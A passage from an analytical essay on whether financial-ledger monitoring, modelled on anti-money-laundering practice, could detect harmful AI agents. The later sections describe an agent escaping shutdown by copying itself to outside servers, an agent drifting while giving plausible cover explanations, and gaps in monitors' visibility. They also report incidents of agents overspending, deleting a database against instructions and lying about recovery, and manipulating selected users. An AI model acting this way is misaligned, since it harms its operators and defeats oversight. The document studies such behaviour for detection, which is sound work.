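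Criminals can also stop laundering and spend the dirty money directly. In economic models where they get some benefit from doing so, stricter rules reduce laundering more than they reduce the underlying crime. A bank might then have fewer suspicious accounts and take this as a sign of success. An agent's operator can avoid bank accounts in much the same way by paying a supplier directly in cryptocurrency.

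### Why the system is so hard to evaluate

After half a century of anti-money-laundering rules, there should be better evidence of their effects. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, give two reasons why there isn't. There is no credible estimate of the total amount laundered, worldwide or by country, or of most of the serious harms the rules are supposed to prevent, so nobody can measure a reduction. They also found that governments had made very little attempt to evaluate how well any particular measure achieves its goals.

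Officials don't agree on the goals either. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, describes asking policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors around the European Union what the policy was for. Their answers included reducing money laundering, confiscating criminals' assets, fighting tax evasion and complying with FATF's recommendations. A country could comply very well with those recommendations without preventing any crime.

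FATF assesses effectiveness as well as compliance, and in 2016 it judged that the United States performed reasonably well. Pol objects that FATF relabels activities and outputs as outcomes in its effectiveness ratings. Judge and Kashyap raise a related concern about FATF's use of the number of laundering charges. They cite research by Tino Cuéllar, then a law professor, who found that a main effect of American laundering laws in the 1990s was to lengthen the sentences of low-level drug offenders, because prosecutors added laundering charges to ordinary drug cases. A rise in such charges would look like progress against money laundering under FATF's measure.

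Even the banks don't find out which of their reports were useful. A 2021 law required the Justice Department to publish yearly statistics on how the reports are used, including how often they contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted supplied these statistics, and that most agencies don't collect such data. FinCEN therefore can't give banks full feedback. A bank can count how many alerts its analysts turn into reports, but that measures only how often its analysts think an alert is worth reporting.

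Missed cases are even harder to count, though some came to light because people confessed. In 2009 the IRS began offering lower penalties to taxpayers who disclosed secret offshore accounts. Judge and Kashyap report that over the following years more than 100,000 people came forward through this and related programmes and paid over $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. Most of them had presumably escaped detection until then, so their number gives a rough minimum for how many people the authorities had missed. Nobody can calculate recall from it, because an unknown number of people kept quiet, and later laws have made offshore accounts harder to hide.

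### TD Bank

Monitoring can also catch very little because a bank doesn't apply it to most transactions. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024.

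According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank deliberately excluded all domestic automated clearing house transfers (electronic transfers used for wages and bills), most cheques and many other types of transaction from its monitoring software. It also added no new alert rules between 2014 and late 2022. Senior executives didn't let the bank's budget grow from year to year, a policy known internally as the "flat cost paradigm".

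Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. The largest made big cash deposits into accounts in other people's names and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The deposits fell under the oldest anti-money-laundering rule, which requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. But in their reports the employees omitted the person who brought in the cash, and a graph neural network would not have solved that problem.

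TD Bank monitored only 8% of its transactions, so if laundering was spread evenly across all of them, even a perfect monitor would have found only 8% of it. The bank's failure is therefore very weak evidence against alert rules or account graphs. More than $5 billion also passed through accounts the bank had already decided to close, so part of the failure was not one of detection.

The TD Bank case is much better evidence about whether to leave monitoring to private firms. A bank pays for its own monitoring, but most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. TD Bank's regulators and internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, and for years the bank did little about them. Probably few banks have been this bad, but lesser lapses are common. GAO found that regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for Bank Secrecy Act violations each year from fiscal 2015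 to 2018, although only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's compliance programme as a whole. A cloud company that had to monitor its customers for harmful agents would have the same incentive to spend little on it. It would also have a reason not to look too closely at customers who were renting more and more servers, because they would be a growing source of revenue.

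A national seizure rate of 1% could result from good monitoring that banks rarely apply, poor monitoring that they apply everywhere, or good reports that investigators don't have time to read. Each problem would need a different remedy, and the rate alone can't show which is the main one.

### From launderers to agents

Anyone who monitors ledgers for harmful agents will also start without knowing the base rate. A bank can check how many of its flags were correct, but it can't calculate its recall without knowing how many harmful agents it missed. An AI company that finds a harmful run in its own logs could tell the bank which account the agent used, and the bank could check whether its monitor had flagged that account. Banks can rarely make this check for launderers, and it wouldn't cover fraudsters who run their own models.

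The comparison is weaker where anti-money-laundering work relies on knowing who people are. Through FinCEN, investigators can ask thousands of banks at once whether they have accounts for a named suspect. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per subject. An agent has no legal name to search for. Investigators could search for its operator instead, if they knew who that was, but the results would include the operator's legitimate accounts as well.

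Much of the deterrent also depends on having a person to punish. IRS cases with reports led to an average prison sentence of 42 months. The prospect of prison may discourage someone from using an agent for fraud, but it does not deter a misaligned agent, whose operator may not know that anything is wrong. In that case, the bank's power to freeze the account matters much more than the report it files.

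Banks can legally share information about a suspect whose accounts are spread among them, as an operator's might be. More than 7,200 American institutions have registered to share information about suspected laundering or terrorism, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025, or 1.4% of the total. A similar channel between banks and cloud companies might also see little use.

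The closest precedent for agents may be terrorist financing. A launderer's money comes from a crime, but a terrorist can spend lawful wages on an attack, just as an agent can spend its operator's lawful money on something harmful. Judge and Kashyap call detecting terrorist financing a very different aim from tracing criminal gains, even though banks use the same records for both. Of the five FBI programmes, international terrorism had by far the lowest share of investigations linked to banks' reports, at 15.1%. Perhaps terrorists move less money, or terrorism investigations begin more often with tips and intercepted messages. Both explanations would apply to an agent that spends little to cause harm, but less to one that rents thousands of servers.

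Banks seem to be better at spotting suspicious transactions when someone tells them what to look for. In late 2022 FinCEN analysed reports about Russian money and found 454 that described transactions linked to oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions. Most of these reports referred to guidance FinCEN had issued earlier. To write similar guidance on harmful agents, FinCEN would need enough confirmed cases to know what the agents' payments look like.

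## What anti-money-laundering monitoring costs

Private firms pay for most of the work that goes into the reports governments receive. In a proposed rule, FinCEN (2026) estimates that about 369,000 American businesses must run anti-money-laundering programmes. Nearly 9,000 of these are banks and credit unions, and most of the others are outlets that act as agents for money-transfer companies and similar firms. Monitoring also burdens customers when banks close their accounts, delay their payments or search their records.

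### What banks spend

GAO estimated that 11 banks and credit unions each spent between about $14,000 (a small credit union) and about $21 million (one of the largest banks) directly on compliance in 2018. Small institutions spent a larger share of their operating expenses, about 2% at the three smallest compared with 0.6% at the three largest. Even a tiny bank has to train its staff and have someone independent test its programme.

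Customer checks made up the largest share of the cost, 29% on average, and reporting made up 28%. The banks spent an average of $15 on checks for each new account. Staff needed about half an hour to collect and review the information for a personal account and more than an hour for a business account. If agents could open bank accounts as easily as they now open accounts with Cloudflare, they could create this work much faster than bank staff could do it.

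The cost of a suspicious activity report varied enormously.

| Institution in GAO's sample | Reports filed in 2018 | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| Very large bank A | 3,712 | $1,325 |
| Very large bank B | 6,757 | $499 |
| Large community bank A | 9 | $4,088 |
| Large community bank B | 51 | $309 |
| Small community bank B | 2 | $17,773 |

The bank with the cheapest reports mostly reported customers who had split up cash deposits to stay below $10,000, and each case took less than two hours. The two most expensive reports concerned possible fraud involving older customers and took about 80 hours each. A report on a suspected agent would probably be closer in cost to the fraud reports, because an analyst would have to find out who runs the agent and what it is for. On average, 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting went to monitoring and investigating alerts, and about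 7% to completing and filing the reports.

GAO's sample is too small to represent all banks, and its estimates leave out fines and overheads such as office space. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that they employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance. That is an average of $126 million per bank, six times as much as the biggest spender in GAO's sample. Size may explain part of the gap, since some of the institute's members had more than $500 billion in assets. But the members also had a reason to give high estimates, because the institute wants lighter rules.

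Ten of the 11 banks GAO studied charged customers no special fee for compliance. Some said they set interest rates and account fees to cover their general expenses, so customers pay for the monitoring indirectly. The eleventh, a credit union, charged money-services businesses (firms such as cheque cashers and money transmitters) a monthly fee for the extra work they caused.

### How few alerts lead to a report

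Most of the work goes into alerts that come to nothing.

| Stage | 19 large banks, 2017 (Bank Policy Institute) | Large community bank A, 2018 (GAO) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | About 7,000 |
| Investigations | Not given | 60 |
| Suspicious activity reports | More than 640,000, or 4% of alerts | 9, or 0.1% of alerts |
| Reports that law enforcement followed up | A median of 4%, among banks that keep count | Not given |

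If the 4% follow-up rate applied to all 640,000 reports, investigators would have followed up about 26,000 of them, or one for every 625 alerts. This estimate is rough because the rate is a median from those members that record police inquiries. It also understates how much investigators use the reports, since they can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the banks that filed them. The institute doesn't mention this, and a low figure supports its argument that the system wastes money.

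A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that the alerts were a waste. The community bank's nine reports cost about $37,000, or roughly $5 per alert, which is a reasonable price for a quick look at an odd payment. The problem is the number of alerts. EY (2018), a consultancy, surveyed mainly European banks and found that the share of alerts that became reports had not improved since 2014, even though banks kept investing in their controls.

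### Why higher fines can make reports less useful

Banks also file reports to protect themselves. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this as a case of the boy who cried wolf. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, treats the bank as an honest informant that knows more about its customers than the government does but can pass on very little of it. The model works as follows:

1. The bank pays to examine a transaction and forms an impression of it, which may be wrong.
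2. It decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. Investigators see only whether there is a report, and can't tell how suspicious the bank was.
3. Investigators divide their effort between reported and unreported transactions.
4. If they prove that an unreported transaction was laundering, the government fines the bank. The bank pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

The bank therefore files a report whenever

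p × I × F > c

where p is the chance that the transaction is laundering, I is the chance that investigators would discover this without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of reporting.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank judges each transaction correctly 90% of the time. It will find 108 transactions suspicious, including 9 that are laundering, and 892 ordinary, including 1 that is laundering. A report costs $100, and investigators have time to examine 60 transactions. In Takáts's model they look harder where laundering is more likely, so if the bank reports only the suspicious transactions, they examine 54 of those and 6 of the other 892. The expected fine for a transaction that looks ordinary is therefore 1/892 × 6/892 × F, which is the chance that it is laundering, times the chance that investigators examine it, times the fine.

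| Fine | Expected fine for not reporting a suspicious transaction | Expected fine for not reporting an ordinary one | What the bank reports | Laundering cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | Nothing | 0.6 |
| $1 million | $561 | $7.54 | The 108 suspicious ones | 4.5 |
| $20 million | $11,211 | $151 | All 1,000 | 0.6 |

If the fine is $1 million, the bank reports the payments it finds suspicious, and investigators uncover nearly half the laundering. If the fine is $20 million, reporting every payment is cheaper for the bank than risking the fine on even the most ordinary one. Investigators then have 1,000 identical-looking reports and can't tell which to check first, so they do no better than if the bank had reported nothing. In this example, the bank's behaviour changes when the fine reaches about $13.3 million.

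Takáts's remedies are lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the example, a $60 fee would raise the cost of a report to $160, above the $151 expected fine, so the bank would stop reporting ordinary transactions even with the $20 million fine in place. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, because they are meant to change each bank's incentives rather than raise money.

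Less intuitively, fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and be more likely to catch a bank's omissions. If investigators in the example had time for 90 cases, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached about $8.8 million.

Takáts supports the model with American data. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports from banks grew more than twice as fast after 2001 as in the late 1990s. Prosecutions for money laundering declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN complained that firms were filing reports whether or not they found the conduct suspicious. This evidence fits the model, but it could also have other explanations, such as prosecutors turning to other crimes. Takáts also assumes that the amount of laundering stayed about the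 same, which nobody can measure well.

Evidence from Italy is more favorable to inspections. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data to track banks' reports before and after inspections and compare them with other banks' reports. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure makes reports more useful when pressure is low and does harm only past a certain point. The finding suggests that Italian inspections had not pushed banks past that point.

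The model probably overestimates the harm from over-reporting. Real reports contain names and other details, so investigators can search them for a particular person instead of reading them all. An extra report can still help with such a search, even if it makes new suspects harder to find. Law enforcement agencies told GAO they worried about losing information if Congress raised the reporting thresholds. Doubling the thresholds would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% and cash reports by 65% in 2018.

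### Closed accounts and delayed payments

A bank can also avoid a fine by refusing customers. All but the largest of the 11 banks GAO reviewed limited certain products, customers or locations to reduce compliance costs. At least six refused accounts to money-services businesses, and one small bank decided not to open a branch near a university because monitoring the many international students would have cost too much. Neither decision required evidence against a particular customer.

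Larger surveys also found many closures. In a GAO survey, 40 of the 86 responding banks that served money transmitters had closed at least one such account for reasons related to money laundering between 2014 and 2016. Some of the customers had failed to provide information, but others cost more to monitor than they brought in. An estimated 80% of banks along the border with Mexico had closed accounts over laundering concerns, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018). About the same share (±11 percentage points) limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers who drew extra attention from regulators, according to regreport.info (2018). These surveys count banks, so they don't show how many customers lost an account or how many of those were innocent.

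When a bank closes an account, the monitor also loses information. A money transmitter that loses its bank may move to one that checks less, or do more of its business in cash.

Customers whose payments are delayed may not find out why. American law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and a cautious bank may say nothing at all. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), regulators clarified in September 2026 that a bank may tell a customer that a delay or account closure relates to suspected fraud, and may ask about the purpose of a payment. An honest operator who knows why the bank has held an agent's payment can look in the agent's logs for an explanation.

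### The privacy cost of watching everyone

Banks examine all their customers' payments to find a few launderers. In 2017, the Bank Policy Institute's members had about 2.36 million high-risk customers, whom they checked more closely than ordinary customers. A median of roughly 6% were the subject of a suspicious activity report, and 0.3% of a follow-up inquiry by the police.

A false report can stay in a government database without the customer knowing. Takáts mentions Bob Dole, a former leader of the US Senate, as the subject of one mistaken report. FinCEN places some limits on who can search the database. It turned down about 39% of the 103 law enforcement agencies that applied for direct access from 2015 to 2018, and it inspects the agencies that have access and checks their searches for irregular use.

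The government can also reduce the intrusion by collecting less. FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border transfers and to extend the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. In September 2026, however, it renewed an order requiring money-services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. The new order covers a smaller area because it applies to specific ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico instead of whole counties.

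Monitoring agents through ledgers would intrude on privacy in a similar way. A payment record reveals much less than a trajectory, which may contain the user's emails or medical questions. But a bank usually can't tell which customers use agents, so it would have to search every customer's payments, including those of people who have never used one.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US Treasury now makes many of the same complaints as the banks. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate in 2018 on behalf of large banks, said that examiners judged banks by things they could count, such as alerts and reports, and did not consider whether the reports had helped to catch anyone. In 2025 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, criticised supervision for its "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". FinCEN and the bank regulators followed in October with guidance meant to stop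 firms from spending effort on reports that investigators don't need.

The largest change is the rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to judge programmes by results. Banks would put more effort into higher-risk customers and less into lower-risk ones. If a bank has set up a proper programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This comes close to the fine-free zone that Takáts suggested, but without a fee for useless reports. FinCEN's director would also consider whether a bank gives investigators highly useful information and uses effective new tools such as AI. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July.

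FinCEN also hopes the rule will discourage banks from turning away whole categories of customers. That may work where banks turn customers away because they fear examiners, but it won't help a customer whose account is unprofitable because monitoring it takes so long.

Other changes reduce what banks and the government know about companies. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their true owners to the government, which removed a database that banks had hoped to use for their own checks (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). Banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them, but a November proposal would make permanent an exemption from repeating the check each time such a customer opens another account (Newsroom America, 2026, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*). The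 exemption saves work on honest firms, but it would also apply to a company that opens one account after another for its AI agents.

Lighter supervision has not ended large fines. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer and its second action against the firm. TD Bank's failure to monitor 92% of its transaction volume would presumably still count as systemic under the proposed rule. A bank with less extreme failures might avoid that finding because, under the proposal, examiners and auditors should not replace a bank's reasonable judgement of its risks with their own. A bank that wrongly considered agents low-risk could spend very little on monitoring them.

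American reformers mostly blame the old system for making banks do too much of the wrong work, while the European Union has focused on differences in how strictly national supervisors enforced the rules. A regulation adopted in 2024 is due to replace many national rules with a single set in July 2027. A new authority in Frankfurt, AMLA, began work in 2025 and is due to supervise some of the riskiest cross-border firms directly from 2028.

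### Fining firms that miss a harmful agent

A government could fine banks or cloud companies for every harmful agent they failed to report, but they would have little experience of recognising such agents, and in Takáts's model poor judgement makes over-reporting more likely. If the bank in the example were right only 70% of the time, it would start to report everything at a fine of about $900,000, rather than $13.3 million. The $1 million fine that worked well for laundering would then produce 1,000 useless reports.

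Firms also have more reason to report everything when the harm is easy to see. Most laundering is never discovered, so a bank that misses it will probably escape a fine. An agent that shuts down a hospital's computers is much harder to overlook, and investigators would soon ask which cloud company had rented it a server. If every missed case were discovered, a firm whose judgement was right 90% of the time would report everything once the fine exceeded $89,200. That threshold would rise to about $9 million if only one account in 10,000 belonged to a harmful agent. Nobody knows the true share, so a government could easily set the fine far too high or too low.

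Many firms would find it cheaper to ban agents than to report them. The banks GAO studied could refuse money transmitters because they knew which customers they were. But a ban on agents would mainly affect operators who admit to using them, so others would learn not to disclose it. This would undermine Denton's proposal to register the wallets that agents control, because registration would identify honest operators as customers to avoid. Small cloud companies would have the strongest reason to refuse agents if compliance costs them proportionally more, as it does small banks.

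With no penalty, a cloud company would have the same reason to neglect monitoring as TD Bank did. A regulator could instead plant harmless test agents and penalise a company both for missing them and for flagging or closing honest accounts, which would remove the advantage of reporting everyone. The test's value would still depend on how well the regulator understands the behaviour of harmful agents, and a company could learn to recognise the test agents.

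## Which harms reach a ledger, and how soon

Penalising a cloud company for missing a harmful agent makes sense only if the agent left a trace in the company's records early enough for somebody to act. Supporters of ledger monitoring assume that it will, because an agent working on a large scale has to get its resources from firms that keep accounts. Two reports from 2026 list signs that might help people recognise an AI system that is escaping human control, but payments play only a small part in both lists.

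### Seven indicators

Cold War intelligence agencies tried to anticipate missile launches by listing what an enemy would probably do beforehand and watching for it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to AI. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of a goal the system learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. Its warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, when control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work.

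Unauthorised resource acquisition is the indicator closest to ledger monitoring. It covers a system's own attempts to get outside resources it isn't allowed to have, such as by using restricted networks, raising its own permissions, manipulating people into helping, or copying data out to maintain a lasting presence elsewhere. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect it to appear as odd calls to outside services, unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests or attempts to copy data out. They don't list payments, and a bank that doesn't know the operator's budget can't tell whether a purchase was unauthorised.

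### Escaped agents and drifting agents

Five researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce published *Signals in the Noise* in June 2026. The paper examines what people outside governments and AI companies could detect. The team spent twelve weeks reviewing the literature and interviewing 14 unnamed experts, including AI security engineers, human rights investigators and people who track weapons programmes from public sources. The paper doesn't cover human misuse of AI, such as fraud committed with agents.

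The paper bases its analysis on two threat models. In one, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and labour. In the paper's example, an agent inside an AI company expects its developers to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses compromised credentials to copy itself to outside cloud machines. It starts paying for more computing power only after several copies are running, using cryptocurrency it has earned by reporting software bugs. A cryptocurrency exchange would have nothing to examine until that last stage.

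In the other model, an institution gives an agent legitimate access and the agent drifts from what the institution wants. The example is a defence ministry's logistics system that reroutes supplies and makes purchases the ministry's commanders didn't intend, while giving plausible explanations. After six months the ministry depends on the system too heavily to override it easily. All the system's purchases reach a ledger, but all are authorised.

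The paper recommends concentrating on drifting agents for now, because AI systems already have the abilities that drifting requires. At the time of writing, they had not fully demonstrated the abilities needed for a successful escape. The paper also reported no confirmed case of a rogue AI, but that was before the intrusions by AI agents in July 2026.

### Twelve traces

The team rated 12 traces by how feasible each would be to detect from public sources and how much it would reveal.

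| Trace | Feasibility | Value if found | Type of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, posted by users, in which an AI manipulates or disobeys | High | High | Both |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High | Both |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Escaped |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High | Drifting |
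| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other servers | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High | Escaped |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium | Drifting |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium | Both |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Both |
| Security weaknesses of AI vendors and their components | Medium | Medium | Drifting |
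| Habits in setting up servers, such as favourite domain names | Medium | Medium | Escaped |
| Odd decisions, such as replaying patterns from training data | Medium | Medium | Escaped |
| Activity at a pace or for a length of time no human could manage | Medium | Low | Both |

Procurement records and budgets are the only financial records in the table. Elsewhere the paper describes billing anomalies, purchases of computing power and cryptocurrency flows as complementary evidence on escaped agents. But it says little is known about the financial traces agents leave and calls for dedicated research on them.

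The two best-rated traces are in what an AI writes or produces. The paper's evidence for the first comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which analysed more than 183,000 conversations that users had shared publicly. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. This is a form of trajectory monitoring by outsiders, using fragments that users chose to publish. It can't show how common such incidents are, because people are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one.

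The fifth row offers more support for ledger monitoring. The paper rates the chance of noticing that an agent has copied itself to other servers as low using public sources, but high if a regulator can obtain the private data. A cloud company already has much of that data for its own machines.

These ratings are the team's working judgements, and nobody has tested them on real cases or measured a false positive rate. They are also not entirely consistent. The team rates inhuman pace medium for feasibility in the summary table, but rates timing patterns low in the chapter on behaviour because a capable agent could imitate human working hours.

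### Traffic to the companies that run the models

The paper's boldest claim is that someone watching network traffic can see when an agent contacts a remote model, even though encryption hides the content. Most agents send a request at every step of reasoning to a company that runs the model for them. The strongest models need so much hardware that few companies can run them. One interviewee put the minimum at 8 to 16 specialised processors, and at 72 or more for some designs. An agent on a cheap laptop therefore still has to contact one of a few known addresses.

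The paper calls this the "single most reliable" detection point, quoting one interviewee, a cybersecurity director. The chapter on infrastructure draws on only four interviews. The three experts interviewed for the chapter on behaviour agreed that an AI's output was the most reliable way to tell an autonomous system from one that a human directs. The paper's table rates the feasibility of watching traffic as only medium.

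The interviews also explain why it isn't higher. Programmers send the same kind of traffic to the same companies all day, so traffic stands out only when its scale or timing is unusual, and a rogue agent's use of computing power is hard to distinguish from ordinary automated work. An engineer who had spent years trying to flag odd server behaviour automatically said "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better. Another interviewee thought looking for technical differences between agents and humans was futile, and recommended watching for harmful results, whoever causes them.

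Spending is no easier to interpret. The paper estimates that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens a day at a cost of about $75, or $2,250 a month. A small software firm could easily spend that much. Some model providers let business customers turn off logging of what they send and receive. The provider may then have little more than the account, the amount of use and the invoice, and be hardly better able than a bank to interpret the spending.

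An agent that runs a downloaded model on its operator's own hardware sends no such requests and receives no such invoice. The paper estimates that it leaves almost no outside traces. A software engineer told the team that this mattered little for now, because models on consumer machines costing under $5,000 reason poorly. That argument doesn't apply to an operator who owns a proper server, and it will weaken as small models improve. If the agent buys something, however, the seller still receives a payment.

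### Seven harms and their entries

Whether a ledger is useful depends on the harm. In the table below, the delay is the time before a record-keeper has an entry that somebody could act on. The cloud delays of minutes and of up to a day come from InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). Most of the other delays are rough estimates.

| Harm | Ledger it touches | Usual delay | Can anyone undo it? |
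|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Bank or card accounts of the victim and the recipient | Seconds if software catches it, days or weeks if the victim has to notice | Often for cards, seldom for instant transfers or cryptocurrency |
| Buying computing power | The cloud company's activity log and bill | Minutes in the log, up to a day in cost data, up to a month on the bill | The company can stop the machines, but not reverse what they did |
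| Using stolen computing power | The victim's cloud account, or none if the victim owns the machines | The same for a cloud account, possibly never for owned machines | The victim can cut off access, but copies elsewhere survive |
| Data theft | Usually none, at most a charge for storage or traffic | Up to a month, or never | No |
| Sabotage of code | A code repository or package registry | The upload appears at once, but the fault may go unnoticed for months | People can restore the code, but not always repair the damage |
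| Manipulation of people | None, unless somebody pays or signs something | Whenever the victim pays or complains | Sometimes the payment, rarely the decision |
| Drift in procurement | Orders, contracts and payments to suppliers | Each entry is immediate, but the pattern takes months | The buyer can cancel contracts, at a cost |

The premise that harmful agents must leave ledger entries holds well for buying computing power and for most fraud, but it fails for much data theft and manipulation. Data theft is the worst case in the table because the harm is permanent and there may be no entry at all. If extra traffic does show up on a bill, it does so weeks after the thief got the data.

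An entry may also look normal. *Signals in the Noise* describes a 2023 test by Apollo Research in which a model acting as a trader used inside information and then invented a justification. A broker would have recorded an ordinary trade. An entry's details can also be false. In a project by researchers at Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, an agent published an app in Apple's App Store. In a separate instance, an agent made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until the researchers read its logs.

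When attackers steal computing power, the charge appears on the victim's account. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon Web Services (AWS) $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to run AI models, and the agency was charged $14,000 for a single day. Almost any rule would flag a charge about a thousand times the usual monthly bill, but the agency learned of it from its credit card.

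Agents can destroy things without stealing or buying anything. In December 2025, an AWS coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A cloud company's log would show such a deletion at once, but among thousands that engineers intended. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount a worse case from 2025, in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions and filled it with over 4,000 invented user records. It then falsely told its users that they couldn't restore the old data, which delayed the recovery. People may therefore have to test for themselves whether a harm is reversible.

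Manipulation can be both invisible in ledgers and hard to find in trajectories. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to pick out the users who were open to manipulation, even when they were only 2% of users, and behaved well with everyone else. A reviewer who samples a few conversations would probably see only the good behaviour. Bank records would show signs of the manipulation only if it was aimed at getting money.

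Drift in procurement, by contrast, is slow. *Signals in the Noise* suggests watching for signs such as spending that concentrates on fewer suppliers, budgets that depart from an institution's stated strategy, and contract changes that keep widening an AI system's role. Public records of government purchasing go back decades, so analysts have a baseline. If the harm takes six months to build up, a review every three months may be often enough. But a ministry might buy more from one supplier because that supplier has become cheaper, and outsiders would need to know what the ministry wanted before they could call the change drift.

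### Refusing a payment and reporting one

Financial ledgers can reveal fraud at very different speeds. A card issuer has to answer a payment request while the buyer waits, so its software scores the request for fraud risk within about a second and can refuse it before any money moves. If the issuer approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder can still dispute it later.

A payment through an instant transfer system such as Britain's Faster Payments usually arrives within seconds, and the sender's bank can seldom recover the money once the recipient has moved it to another account. The bank's best chance of preventing a loss is to hold a suspicious payment before the money leaves.

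Suspicious activity reports are much slower. An American bank normally has 30 days to file one after it first detects facts that may call for a report, and up to 60 days if it has no suspect to name. If the laundering is ongoing, the bank must also telephone the authorities immediately. These deadlines don't include the time the bank takes to notice the activity, and filing a report doesn't stop the payments.

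Suppose a hijacked agent sends $50 to a new recipient every ten seconds. A bank that blocks the tenth new recipient in a day will stop it after 90 seconds, with $450 gone. If the bank only raises an alert and an analyst reads it the next morning, the agent could make 8,640 payments in the first 24 hours, worth $432,000, provided the account holds that much. The bank has the same entries to work from in both cases, but its software has the authority to refuse a payment only in the first. A bank will grant that authority more readily if the rule makes few mistakes.

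Refusing a payment is less useful against a cloud bill, because cloud companies usually charge after the customer has used the machines. Only the cloud company can block the computing in time.

### The DN42 bill

A case from May 2026 shows how quickly an agent can spend money without stealing anything. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account by a member of DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 introduced itself on DN42's code-hosting site as "a friendly AI agent". It asked the administrators to register it so that it could index the network, and mentioned that its AWS access would expire the following week.

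The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account, according to InfoQ. The agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case of failure. It then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole system. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The operator found out about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. In a software company's blog post about the case, Kelly cautions that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's messages.

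This should be an easy case for ledger monitoring, because the agent bought computing power from a large company under a real account, made no attempt to hide, and spent over a thousand times what the task required. But the entries the operator relied on came too late. InfoQ reports that AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, and that its budget alerts use the same delayed data. AWS's log of commands for the same servers records a launch within minutes.

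The money an agent spends before somebody stops it is roughly

L = r × (d + t)

where r is its rate of spending, d is the delay before the record appears and t is the time someone takes to respond. If the DN42 agent spent its $6,531 evenly over 24 hours, r was about $272 an hour. The table compares it with the agent that costs $75 a day.

| Record that someone watches | d + t | DN42 agent | Agent at $75 a day |
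|---|---|---|---|
| Log of commands | 15 minutes | $68 | $1 |
| Cost data | 25 hours | $6,800 | $78 |
| Monthly bill | 32 days | $209,000 | $2,400 |

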